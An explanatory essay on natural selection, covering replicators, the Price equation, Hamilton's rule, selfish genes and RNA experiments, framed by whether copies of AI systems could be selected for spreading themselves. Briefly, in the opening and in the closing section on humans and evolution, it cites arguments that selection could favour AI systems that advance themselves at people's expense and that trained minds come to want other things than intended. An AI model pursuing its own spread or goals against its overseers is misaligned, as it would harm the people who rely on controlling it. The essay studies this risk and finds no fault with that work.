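# Natural selection as selection for replication, and the risk that AI systems come to pursue it

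## What is natural selection, and what does it need in order to work?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more descendants become more common in a population. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858, and Darwin used it to explain how an organ as intricate as the eye could have arisen without a designer. Biologists have since applied it to viruses, to the cells inside one body and to molecules in test tubes. Other scholars have applied it to ideas, economies and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

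If people and machines keep making altered copies of AI systems, the systems that spread best will outnumber the rest, and the traits that help them spread may not be traits that anyone wanted. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the likely result is AI systems that advance themselves in ways that harm people. Others expect people to keep deciding which systems to copy, much as farmers decide which cattle to breed, and think the systems will stay domesticated. Judging between these views takes some biology and a little algebra, starting with what natural selection needs in order to work.

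### Three conditions

In a herd of deer, some run faster than others. Wolves catch the slow ones more often, so the fast ones leave more fawns, and fawns tend to inherit their parents' speed. Over generations, the herd gets faster.

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ in their traits (variation), those differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. Fitness here means the number of copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with its rivals. Strength and health matter only to the extent that they affect that number.

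The conditions don't require DNA, or even life, which is why Hendrycks could apply them to software. Lewontin himself wrote that a population would evolve whether the resemblance between parent and offspring came from genes, other material in the cell or culture. Natural selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

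His starkest example involves no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutant molecules, some of which copied faster. When the researchers added a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in quantity and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Over 41 minutes, the ordinary RNA would double ten times and the mutant about twenty, so the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA would grow more than a thousandfold. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, because fitness depends on the environment as well as the variant.

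Philosophers have since made Lewontin's wording more precise. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that fitness does not have to pass from parent to offspring, provided the trait does. If tall people have more children than short people, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. He also argued that variation does not have to be random. Selection can act on changes that already tend to be useful, which matters for software because programmers do not edit at random.

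### Genes, replicators and vehicles

Living things inherit traits mainly through genes. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy and pass on, and it often exists in several versions. An organism's genome is all of its hereditary material, which in an animal includes thousands of genes. When a bacterium splits in two, each half gets the entire genome, apart from occasional copying errors. In sexual reproduction, each parent passes on a newly shuffled half of its genome, so a gene may last for a great many lifetimes even though each genome containing it lasts for only one.

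In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed the word "replicator" for whatever plays the gene's role in any process of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his later, very broad definition of a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The important cases for selection are what Dawkins called active replicators, whose own features have some influence on their chances of leaving copies. A gene for swiftness in deer is an active replicator because it helps to keep the deer that carries it alive.

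The deer is something else. Dawkins called it a vehicle: a body that houses replicators and helps to preserve and spread them. The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor", by which he meant anything that deals with its environment as a whole, in such a way that some replicators leave more copies than others. Hull's term is looser. It does not picture the organism as a machine that carries its genes about, and it allows one thing to fill both roles, as the RNA in Spiegelman's tube did. With the two roles separated, the old question of what natural selection selects has two sensible answers, the deer that outran the wolf and the genes that reached the next generation. (Dawkins's further claim, that adaptations exist for the good of genes, concerns what selection maximises and is a separate matter.)

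As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains, Dawkins also distinguished DNA that could have an endless line of descendants, such as the DNA in a hen's egg, from DNA that is a dead end, such as the DNA in her wing. Cells copy both, but only the egg's DNA can take part in evolution over many generations. This distinction will be useful for software too.

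Lewontin (1991) was among those who objected to calling genes "self-replicating", since a cell's proteins make new genes, using the old ones as models. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, accepted the correction but kept the concept of a replicator. A page on a photocopier does not copy itself either, but it can still be copied more than another page because of what is printed on it. He denied, however, that selection requires replicators. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents' generation, and faithful copying is the extreme case of this resemblance.

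### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us when to expect change and leave open how much. For that, biologists use an equation that George Price, a chemist and science journalist who had turned to evolutionary theory, introduced in a short paper in *Nature*, Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

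Here z is any numerical trait, such as running speed, and w is relative fitness, the number of offspring a parent leaves divided by the population's average, so w averages 1. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring, E is the average over all parents, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

Cov(w, z), the selection term, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. E(w Δz), the transmission term, accounts for every change between parent and offspring, including mutation.

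The derivation starts with the offspring's average, which is E(wz) + E(w Δz) because each parent's offspring value, z + Δz, is counted w times. Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), gives the change in the average. Because w averages 1, E(z) equals E(w)E(z), and E(wz) − E(w)E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

That argument assumed nothing about biology. It also assumed nothing that could turn out false, so the equation is an identity and predicts nothing until someone supplies the numbers. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared the equation to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replied that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation is useful in the same way because it gives a general definition of selection and separates selection from everything else.

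Separating selection from transmission is useful where the three conditions mislead. Godfrey-Smith discussed a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth. Richer individuals have more children, and the children of the rich are richer than other children, so variation, fitness differences and inheritance are all present. But children tend to end up a little poorer than their parents. With the right numbers, the population never changes, because a negative transmission term cancels a positive selection term.

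One special case is famous. Let the trait z be fitness itself, written f, and suppose there is no mutation, so that offspring have exactly the fitness of their parents. The transmission term vanishes. Relative fitness w is f divided by its average, and the covariance of f with itself is its variance, a measure of spread. What remains is:

change in average fitness = Var(f) / average f

A variance is never negative, so average fitness can only rise or stay the same. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this result as a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Average fitness can still fall, however, because mutation brings back the transmission term, which usually lowers fitness since most mutations are harmful. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*,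 pointed out that Fisher's own theorem covered only the part of the change that comes from selection. Fisher counted the rest as change in the environment, which for him included the climate, crowding, other species and even the effects of genes on one another. Selection adapts a population to conditions that have already changed by the time it has acted. Price concluded that average fitness, measured by any fixed standard, is about as likely to fall as to rise.

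### A worked example

Suppose a population contains two variants, A and B. In each round, A leaves an average of 1.00 copies per individual and B leaves 1.05. B starts at 1% of the population, with 100 individuals to A's 9,900.

B's growth is easiest to follow through its odds, the number of Bs for each A. The odds begin at 1 to 99 and multiply by 1.05 every round. To become even, they must grow 99-fold, and 1.05 multiplied by itself 94 times is about 98. So after 94 rounds there are some 9,800 Bs, just short of the number of As, and one round later B has the majority. After another 94 rounds, B makes up about 99% of the population. There are still 9,900 As, and no B ever harmed an A or took anything from it. A's share fell to about 1% only because B's numbers grew while A's stayed the same.

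We can check the Price equation against the first round. Average fitness is 0.99 × 1.00 + 0.01 × 1.05 = 1.0005, so B's share rises from 0.01 to 0.01 × 1.05 / 1.0005 = 0.010495, an increase of 0.000495. For the equation, let z be 1 for a B and 0 for an A, so the average of z is B's share. The relative fitness w of a B is 1.05 / 1.0005 = 1.0495. The average of wz is therefore 0.010495, the product of the averages of w and z is 0.01, and the covariance is 0.000495. Every copy of a B is a B, so the transmission term is zero and the equation also gives an increase of 0.000495.

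Fisher's theorem works here too. The variance in fitness is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.00002475. Dividing that by the average fitness, 1.0005, gives an expected rise of about 0.0000247, which matches the actual rise from 1.0005 to 1.0005247. Variance is greatest when the variants are equally common. Around that point, B gains about 1.2 percentage points a round, some 25 times its gain in the first round. A variant with a small advantage can therefore look negligible for a long time and then take over fairly fast.

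This works only if copying is accurate enough. If 4.7% of B's copies came out as A, the transmission term in the first round would be about −0.000495, and B would not spread.

### Breeding and drift

In the example, B might leave more copies because it divides faster, or because a breeder prefers it and gives it more room. Darwin built his case by comparing breeding with life in the wild, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts. Pigeon fanciers choose which birds reproduce, and in the wild the struggle to survive has the same effect without anyone choosing. Biologists call it artificial selection when people choose. The arithmetic is the same either way, because w counts copies whatever their cause, and Godfrey-Smith held that the contrast between natural and artificial has no theoretical importance within biology. Preference and choice also play a part in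 many cases of "natural" selection, as when a peahen picks a mate. For someone trying to predict which traits will spread, though, it matters a good deal whether the fitness values depend on a breeder's wishes or on the variant's own success at spreading.

Drift, unlike selection, is change in a population that comes from chance, where the differences between variants don't affect which ones reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing from an urn of coloured balls. A large sample will roughly match the urn's mixture of colours, but a small one may be quite different. If the small draw is repeated over many generations, a colour can vanish or take over by chance. Selection and drift are hard to tell apart in the field. Since the 1950s, biologists have argued over which of them explains why one population of the land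 snail *Cepaea nemoralis* is mostly pink and another mostly yellow or brown.

Drift is strongest when a variant has few copies, as every new variant does. Suppose a single B appears, and the number of copies each individual leaves varies randomly around its average, following a Poisson distribution. Even with its advantage, the lone B has a 35% chance of leaving no copies in the first round. The chance that a hundred Bs all leave none is practically zero.

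### What could serve as a genome in an AI system

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A large model has many billions of them. Training sets their values by repeatedly adjusting them using a large amount of data. The weights are then stored in ordinary computer files, and copying those files copies the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

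Many AI systems now in use are agents, which take a series of actions toward a goal using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Besides the model's weights, an agent needs ordinary program code to connect the model to its tools, and prompts, which are plain-language instructions on what to do and how to behave.

Of these parts, the weights are most like a bacterium's genome. They are copied whole, without sexual recombination and with almost no errors, and variation arises when somebody trains a copy further. Code and prompts are copied as text, which a person or another AI system can rewrite in minutes.

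Training data is an odder candidate for inheritance. A developer can train a new model on text that an old one wrote, and the new model may pick up the old one's habits without copying any of its weights. Godfrey-Smith's version of the inheritance condition allows this kind of resemblance without replication. Hendrycks listed this among several ways one generation of AI systems can shape the next. Others include direct imitation of earlier systems' behaviour and the reuse of successful designs, datasets and training environments, even for models that developers train from scratch.

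The weights on a disk do nothing by themselves, so the interactor is the running system. It answers the customer or finishes the task, well or badly. The information it picks up during a session is usually a dead end, like the DNA in the hen's wing, and disappears when the session closes. That information can last longer if the agent saves notes that later copies read, or if the developer trains the next model on the transcript.

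Harris uses a broader definition than any of these. In his model, each program designs its own successor, and what is inherited is the entire program. A successor may have little in common with the program that designed it, whereas biological mutations are small and roughly reversible.

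## Does natural selection maximise copies of a genome?

Evolution is often described as maximising copies of an organism's genome, which is close to true for organisms that clone themselves. When a bacterium divides, all of its genes pass into both daughter cells, so whatever helps one gene to spread helps the others just as much. It doesn't matter which cell reproduces. If a cell's death saves several of its sisters, more copies of the genome survive than if it had saved itself. But selection doesn't preserve any particular genome. Mutants that divide faster will replace the cells with the original genome, and bacteria sometimes pick up genes from one another.

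In sexual species, reproduction doesn't copy a parent's whole genome. Human chromosomes come in 23 pairs, and each egg or sperm gets one chromosome from every pair, which allows 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations. The members of a pair also swap segments beforehand, so the real number is far larger. A child inherits half of a parent's genome, a grandchild a quarter on average, and a descendant ten generations later about a thousandth, so even someone with many descendants leaves no complete copy of their genome.

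### The gene's-eye view

Selection can build up an advantage over many generations only in something that lasts that long, and in sexual species only short pieces of DNA do. In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, the biologist George Williams therefore used "gene" for a piece of DNA that the shuffling in sexual reproduction does not divide. He wrote that "Socrates' genes may be with us yet, but not his genotype", meaning his particular combination of genes. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, quotes this passage as the central point. In practice, whether a piece counts as a gene in this sense is a matter of degree, since a short piece is likely to stay intact for longer than a long one.

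Critics objected that most genes affect many parts of the body and most traits depend on many genes, so selection could hardly act on genes one at a time. Williams replied that replacing one version of a gene with another must still have some average effect on fitness across all the bodies that carry it. If that effect is positive, the new version spreads. The other genes in the population are part of its environment, much as the climate is. Selection favours genes that work well with the genes they usually accompany, so it can produce a well-coordinated deer without selecting the deer's genome as a unit.

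Biologists call this the gene's-eye view, and Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* made it famous. A "selfish" gene tends to increase its own propagation at the expense of others. The term doesn't imply that the gene has motives. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* defends asking what a selfish gene is "trying to do", so long as biologists combine the question with formal population genetics.

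### Hamilton's rule

The gene's-eye view explains why an animal might give up some of its own reproduction to help a relative. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for doing so will spread.

Suppose a rare gene makes each of its carriers give up c offspring so that a relative can have b more. An offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting the gene from a parent who carries one copy, so the sacrifice costs c/2 copies of the gene. The relative carries the gene too with some probability r, so the help produces rb/2 copies on average. The gene gains more than it loses when

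rb > c

The number r is called relatedness. If you carry a rare gene, you got it from one of your parents, and that parent had a one-half chance of also passing it to your full sibling, so r is 1/2. For a first cousin, the gene must have come to you from the parent through whom you are related (1/2), and that parent's sibling must carry it (1/2) and have passed it on (1/2), so r is 1/8. For clones, r is 1. Giving up one offspring therefore leaves more copies of the gene if it gives a clone more than one extra offspring, a full sibling more than two, or a first cousin more than eight.

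Suppose 1,000 carriers each give up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more. Of the 1,000 lost offspring, 500 would have inherited the gene. About 500 of the siblings also carry it, and 750 of their 1,500 extra offspring inherit it, so the gene gains 250 copies. If the same help went to first cousins, only 125 of them would carry the gene, about 188 of their 375 extra offspring would inherit it, and the gene would lose about 312 copies.

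The Price equation gives the same rule without assuming that the gene is rare. Let z be an individual's level of helpfulness and z′ that of its social partner, both measured from the population average. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, model reproductive success as a sum of the two effects. In terms of relative fitness:

w = 1 − cz + bz′ + error

If the error is unrelated to z, the selection term is

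Cov(w, z) = −c Var(z) + b Cov(z′, z)

Because Var(z) is positive, dividing by it shows that helpfulness increases when b × Cov(z′, z)/Var(z) is greater than c. The ratio Cov(z′, z)/Var(z) is relatedness, r, which measures how well an individual's trait predicts its partner's, compared with the population average. Relatedness therefore differs from the share of DNA two individuals have in common. Any two humans share nearly all of their DNA, but r between strangers is about zero, because a stranger is no more likely than average to carry a gene that you carry.

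Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, turned the rule into a measure for an individual, which he named inclusive fitness. To calculate it, you start with the number of offspring the individual would have had without its neighbours' help or harm. You then add the effect of its own behaviour on each neighbour's number of offspring, multiplied by its relatedness to that neighbour.

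Leaving out the help received stops us counting the same offspring twice. Wild and West give the example of a gene that makes its carriers help their full siblings. A carrier's help gives its siblings b extra offspring, which count as b/2 once multiplied by relatedness, and leaves the carrier with c fewer of its own. About half of its siblings also have the gene and help in return, which gives the carrier b/2 extra offspring on average. If we credit the carrier with both b/2 terms, the net benefit appears to be b − c. With b at 1.5 and c at 1, that is 0.5, so we would expect the gene to spread. The correct figure is b/2 − c, or −0.25, and the gene declines.

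Natural selection does not lead every organism to maximise copies of its own genome. A mature colony of some termite species has more than a million sterile workers. The genes that help to make them sterile persist because the queen, a close relative, passes on copies.

### Genes that spread at the genome's expense

The genes in a body usually do well or badly together. Each version of a gene has an even chance of getting into a given egg or sperm, so what helps the body to reproduce helps nearly all its genes. The exceptions are meiotic drivers, which are genes or groups of linked genes that get into more than half of an organism's offspring.

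Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, describe the t-haplotype, a stretch of chromosome 17 in house mice. In a male with one copy, it interferes with the tails of the sperm that lack it, so 90% to 100% of his offspring inherit it. Mice with two copies die before birth or are sterile, depending on the version. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that when a carrier of a lethal version mated with another carrier instead of an ordinary mouse, the litter fell from seven pups to four.

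The t-haplotype spreads anyway. Suppose that males with one copy pass it to 95% of their offspring and females pass it to the usual 50%. The average is 72.5%, or 1.45 times the normal rate. While the t-haplotype is rare, hardly any mice inherit two copies, and it would increase even if carriers of both sexes had 30% fewer offspring than other mice. As it becomes common, more mice inherit two copies, and the resulting losses stop its rise. In wild populations, between 0% and about 30% of mice carry it. Selection on the t-haplotype itself can maintain it even though mice would have larger litters without it.

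Selection also favours genes that suppress selfish ones. The Segregation Distorter of fruit flies kills sperm that carry a vulnerable version of the same chromosome, yet fewer than 10% of the copies of that chromosome in any wild population have it. To find out why, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, crossed flies carrying the distorter with 90 inbred strains from North Carolina. When the rival chromosome was vulnerable and no suppressor was present, all of a male's offspring inherited the distorter. But 74 of the 88 strains with vulnerable chromosomes had genes that cut its share to below 90%. Males with one strong suppressor on the X chromosome had 225 offspring on average, compared with 104 for males without it. A gene that restores a male's fertility in this way benefits most of the genome as well as itself.

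*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) argues that this is the usual outcome. The more a selfish gene harms the organism, the more the rest of the genome gains from suppressing it, and the faster suppressors spread. The large majority of genes benefit from a working body, and they generally prevail over the few that spread at its expense.

The majority's success has limits, though. Some selfish DNA spreads by inserting extra copies of itself around the genome, and Presgraves and colleagues report that such elements are the largest single component of many plant, animal and fungal genomes. Most are parasitic, although some have taken on essential functions. Presgraves and colleagues also expect that many meiotic drivers remain undiscovered, since a driver is hard to detect if it is weak, suppressed or already universal in a population. Animals may therefore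 look well designed for reproduction even though their genomes carry a good deal of DNA that does not benefit them.

### Selection for copying and nothing else

In an animal, most genes can spread only if the animal survives and breeds. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) removed that requirement in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*.

The researchers started with the RNA genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature, this RNA has to code for a protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. In the test tube, the researchers supplied the enzyme and the chemical building blocks, so the RNA only had to be copied. After 20 minutes, they moved 0.02 of the tube's 0.25 millilitres into a fresh tube with new supplies, and they repeated this 74 times. Each transfer kept 8% of the molecules, so a variant had to multiply 12.5-fold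 between transfers to keep up its numbers. Over the course of the experiment, they shortened the copying time in steps from 20 minutes to 5, to keep favouring the molecules that finished copying first.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes yielded no more RNA that could produce infectious virus. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme now made RNA 2.6 times as fast as it had from the original, and because each molecule was shorter, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises.

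The experiment ended with no Qβ, though there should have been a great deal of it if selection maximised copies of whatever genome it began with. Selection for copying favoured whatever copied fastest under those conditions, which was a molecule that had lost most of what made it a virus. Selection for copying also doesn't have to produce something that can copy itself. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA never copied itself, because the enzyme copied it. The molecule needed less and less of its own genome because the experimenters provided everything apart from the template.

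Selection does not always simplify. Short molecules spread because they take less time to copy and nothing in the tube required the missing genes, whereas a deer that lost 83% of its genome would not leave more offspring.

### Fast copying and robust copying

Natural selection only favours some existing variants over others under current conditions, without foresight, whereas the word "maximise" suggests a search for the best possible outcome. The Qβ RNA, for example, lost its genes for infecting bacteria because they slowed its replication in the tube, although it would have needed them anywhere else.

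Even among existing variants, the one that copies fastest can lose to a slower one if the mutation rate is high enough and the slower one's mutated offspring do better than the faster one's. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because they picture fitness as a landscape in which each location is a genome and its height is that genome's rate of reproduction. Offspring born on a tall, narrow peak soon mutate off the side, while those born on a low, broad hill mostly land somewhere nearly as high as where they started.

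Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population on a bell-shaped peak:

λ = f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here f is the height of the peak, d is the number of directions in which genomes can vary, and ν is (σ/s)², where σ is the typical size of a mutation and s is the width of the peak. As an example, suppose d = 2 and there are two peaks too far apart for mutation to link them. The first has height 2 and is as wide as a typical mutation, so ν is 1 and λ is 0.76. The second has height 1 and is ten times as wide, so ν is 0.01 and λ is 0.90. Selection favours the lower peak, though its best genome reproduces at half the rate of the taller peak's best genome. If mutations become ten times smaller, λ rises to 1.81 for the taller peak and 0.99 for the lower one, so selection favours the taller peak.

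Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found the same reversal in a real virus. They let two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus adapt to the same cells for about 100 generations. Population A contained the fastest-growing variants, along with a long tail of slow-growing ones. The variants in population B all grew at fairly similar, middling rates. When the researchers mixed the two populations in equal numbers, A outcompeted B. When they added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations, A's advantage shrank as the dose went up, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre B outcompeted A. A second mutagen also helped B relative to A.

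To test whether robustness was the reason, they grew 24 lines from each population in a way that let harmful mutations accumulate. They estimated that an average harmful mutation reduced fitness by about 44% in A and 6% in B. This difference makes it hard to attribute the result to some peculiarity of the chemicals. They also found that B was not simply better at keeping the first mutagen out of its RNA.

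One could reply that B was the fitter population all along. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* treats robustness to mutation as a component of fitness alongside copying speed, so under heavy mutation the flattest is also the fittest. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means that to know which variant is fittest, we have to know how its descendants will fare as well as how fast it copies now. If we define the fittest variant as whichever ends up most common, "selection favours the fittest" is true by definition, and we can't use it to predict which variant will win.

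### When everyone's gain lowers the average

Selection can also make a whole population worse off when an individual's success depends on what others do. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each would have five offspring if neither helped. Helping costs the helper one offspring and gives its partner three more. Two helpers have seven offspring each. If only one helps, the helper has four and its partner has eight.

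In a population of helpers, average fitness is seven offspring. A mutant that doesn't help has eight, so it spreads. If p is the fraction of helpers, a helper has 4 + 3p offspring on average and a non-helper has 5 + 3p. Non-helpers therefore always average one more offspring than helpers, however common they become. By the time the last helper disappears, average fitness has fallen to five. Selection favoured the variant with more offspring at every step, but average fitness kept falling because each new non-helper made the social environment a little worse for the rest.

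In one sense, selection has still maximised something here. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, endorse the idea that maximisation should refer to a rare mutant in a population where everyone else follows an established strategy. A strategy is stable if no mutant does better against it. Not helping is stable, since a lone helper would have four offspring while everyone else has five, but helping is not. If the pairs were full siblings, the result would reverse under Hamilton's rule, because half of the three offspring the partner gains is more than the one the helper loses.

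### Are organisms maximising agents?

Selection preserves genes, but we usually find designs for feeding or escape in whole organisms rather than in single genes. Hamilton concluded that natural selection tends to produce organisms each of which "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The biologist Alan Grafen has done much to defend this as a general principle, and many researchers in animal behaviour rely on it. As *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains, the principle's supporters distinguish genes, the units of selection, from organisms, the units of adaptation. Grafen and Andy Gardner extend the principle to social groups, but only where competition within the group is negligible.

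Wild and West argue that an organism can look as if it is maximising a quantity only if it controls that quantity and selection favours genes that increase it. An organism does not fully control its number of offspring, which depends partly on how much help it gets. Inclusive fitness is meant to satisfy both conditions, since it counts only the effects of the organism's own behaviour.

In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) doubts that the assumptions behind this measure are ever exactly true in real populations. The effects of different individuals' behaviour may not simply add up, for example when two animals hunting together catch more than twice what one would. He thinks the assumptions hold approximately when each new mutation makes only a small difference, which is a kind of weak selection. Hamilton believed, for separate reasons, that complex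 adaptations such as eyes accumulate through such small steps. If Hamilton was right, the approximation is good for the traits that look most designed, and less reliable for a mutation with a large effect.

Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, largely accept this. They concede that other quantities correctly predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models, but argue that inclusive fitness is still indispensable to biologists who study social behaviour. Grafen's side and Birch therefore disagree fairly little, since both treat maximisation as a useful guide to what organisms are like rather than an exact law.

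A newer dispute is over which quantity organisms appear to maximise. In 2019, Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those made possible by others' help. They objected that Hamilton's measure discards all such help, so a termite queen, who can't breed without workers, would have an inclusive fitness of zero and no termite should evolve to be a queen. Wild and West reply that Hamilton's measure removes only help that departs from the population average. If a queen with f offspring swapped roles with a worker related to her by 1/2, she would lose f and gain f/2, so inclusive fitness correctly favours being the queen. They add that Fromhage and Jennions's measure counts some offspring twice and gives the right answer only after a correction that leads back to Hamilton's.

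The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed a different condition in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He argued that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all serve the same overall goal. Conflict between genes can break that unity. A mouse's way of finding food benefits nearly all of its genes alike. But when a male with the t-haplotype makes sperm, the t-haplotype and the genes on the other copy of that chromosome benefit from opposite outcomes, so his traits don't all serve a single goal.

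## Do evolved creatures pursue replication as a goal?

Hearts exist because animals whose blood circulated well left more offspring, but a heart has no objectives. Animals are harder to think about because they do have objectives, which are outcomes that they represent and choose their actions to bring about. A fox chasing a rabbit changes course when the rabbit does, so catching the rabbit is one of its objectives. Selection for replication explains why foxes exist and why they hunt, but it doesn't follow that leaving copies of its genes is also one of a fox's objectives.

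### Carrying out adaptations

Some researchers have come close to saying that evolved creatures pursue replication as a goal. In 1988 Robin Dunbar, who studies primate behaviour, suggested that the varied social strategies within a species might all come from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides argued in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that ideas like this confuse the process that built an animal with the mechanisms inside it.

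Selection on an animal's ancestors determined which genes it could get at conception, without any information about the world it would live in. The animal inherits a collection of adaptations, each of which spread because it solved a recurring problem in the past. Its behaviour helps it reproduce only to the extent that its surroundings resemble those of its ancestors. When we call a trait an adaptation, we are therefore making a claim about the past, as Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*.

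Tooby and Cosmides accepted that some evolved mechanisms seek goals, in that they represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until it comes about. But the states they represent are things like a full stomach, rather than replication. Evolution also involves feedback, and this similarity can lead people to confuse the "goal" of the process with the goal of the animal.

Tooby and Cosmides' main example comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children who grew up together in small groups from infancy showed little sexual interest in one another as adults. Among our ancestors, a child's constant companions were usually siblings, so an aversion to people one grew up with prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz, the same aversion ruled out suitable partners. Someone who thinks people maximise their fitness has to find a hidden reproductive benefit in this, and Tooby and Cosmides remarked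 that it is always possible to invent one. The behaviour can be explained without such a benefit if people are simply acting on an inherited aversion.

In a later essay, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they called organisms "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers". The wiki illustrates the difference with food. People go on liking sugar and fat, which were good signs of nourishment when food was scarce, even when they eat too many calories and too few vitamins. If their taste buds tracked fitness, they would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

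We should expect selection to produce a taste for sugar rather than a desire for descendants. A deer can't represent a gene, let alone predict how a mouthful of grass will affect the number of its great-grandchildren. It can't learn this by trial and error either, since most of the evidence arrives after its death. Sweetness, pain and sexual pleasure provide immediate feedback. Over many generations, selection in effect did the learning, leaving each animal with likes and dislikes that helped its ancestors reproduce.

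Humans can think about genes and descendants, and have long known that sex leads to children. They have often used this knowledge to have sex without having children.

### Fertility where people can choose

Demographers measure fertility as the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, or slightly more where many children die young. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put global fertility at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, think humanity has probably now dropped below replacement for the first time. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they place the global threshold at about 2.2. The UN's central projection puts that drop about two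 decades away.

Fertility in the European Union fell to 1.34 births per woman in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001 (Eurostat, *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions*, 2026). Singapore's was 0.87 in 2025. South Korea's rose that year, but only to 0.8 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). The US birth rate is also the lowest on record, although women over 30 are having more children than before (Mann, *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, 2026). Africa, at 4.0, is the only region the Pew Research Center lists as above replacement.

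Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that fertility has lately dropped most in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling, so the decline isn't limited to rich people with demanding careers.

In modern conditions, people who have more children generally have more descendants, and most people who could have more children choose not to. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites a study of men in New Mexico whose number of grandchildren rose almost in a straight line with their number of children. This is evidence against the possibility that parents who have two children and invest heavily in both end up with more grandchildren than parents who have five.

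### Wanting children and wanting copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, use human evolution as their main example of a process that selects for one thing but produces minds that want other things. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes an early version of this argument from Soares. He says our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and couldn't have reasoned about inclusive fitness. Once their descendants could, they still didn't eat and mate for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms.

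Many people want children, but that is different from wanting as many copies of their genes as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *A lot of people want kids*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If men had that second desire, they would compete to donate to sperm banks, and the banks could charge them. In reality, the banks have to pay donors. Most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children and didn't try.

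Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine that doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery that prevented every illness and left the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually accept, which would show that parents love their children but don't care about the DNA.

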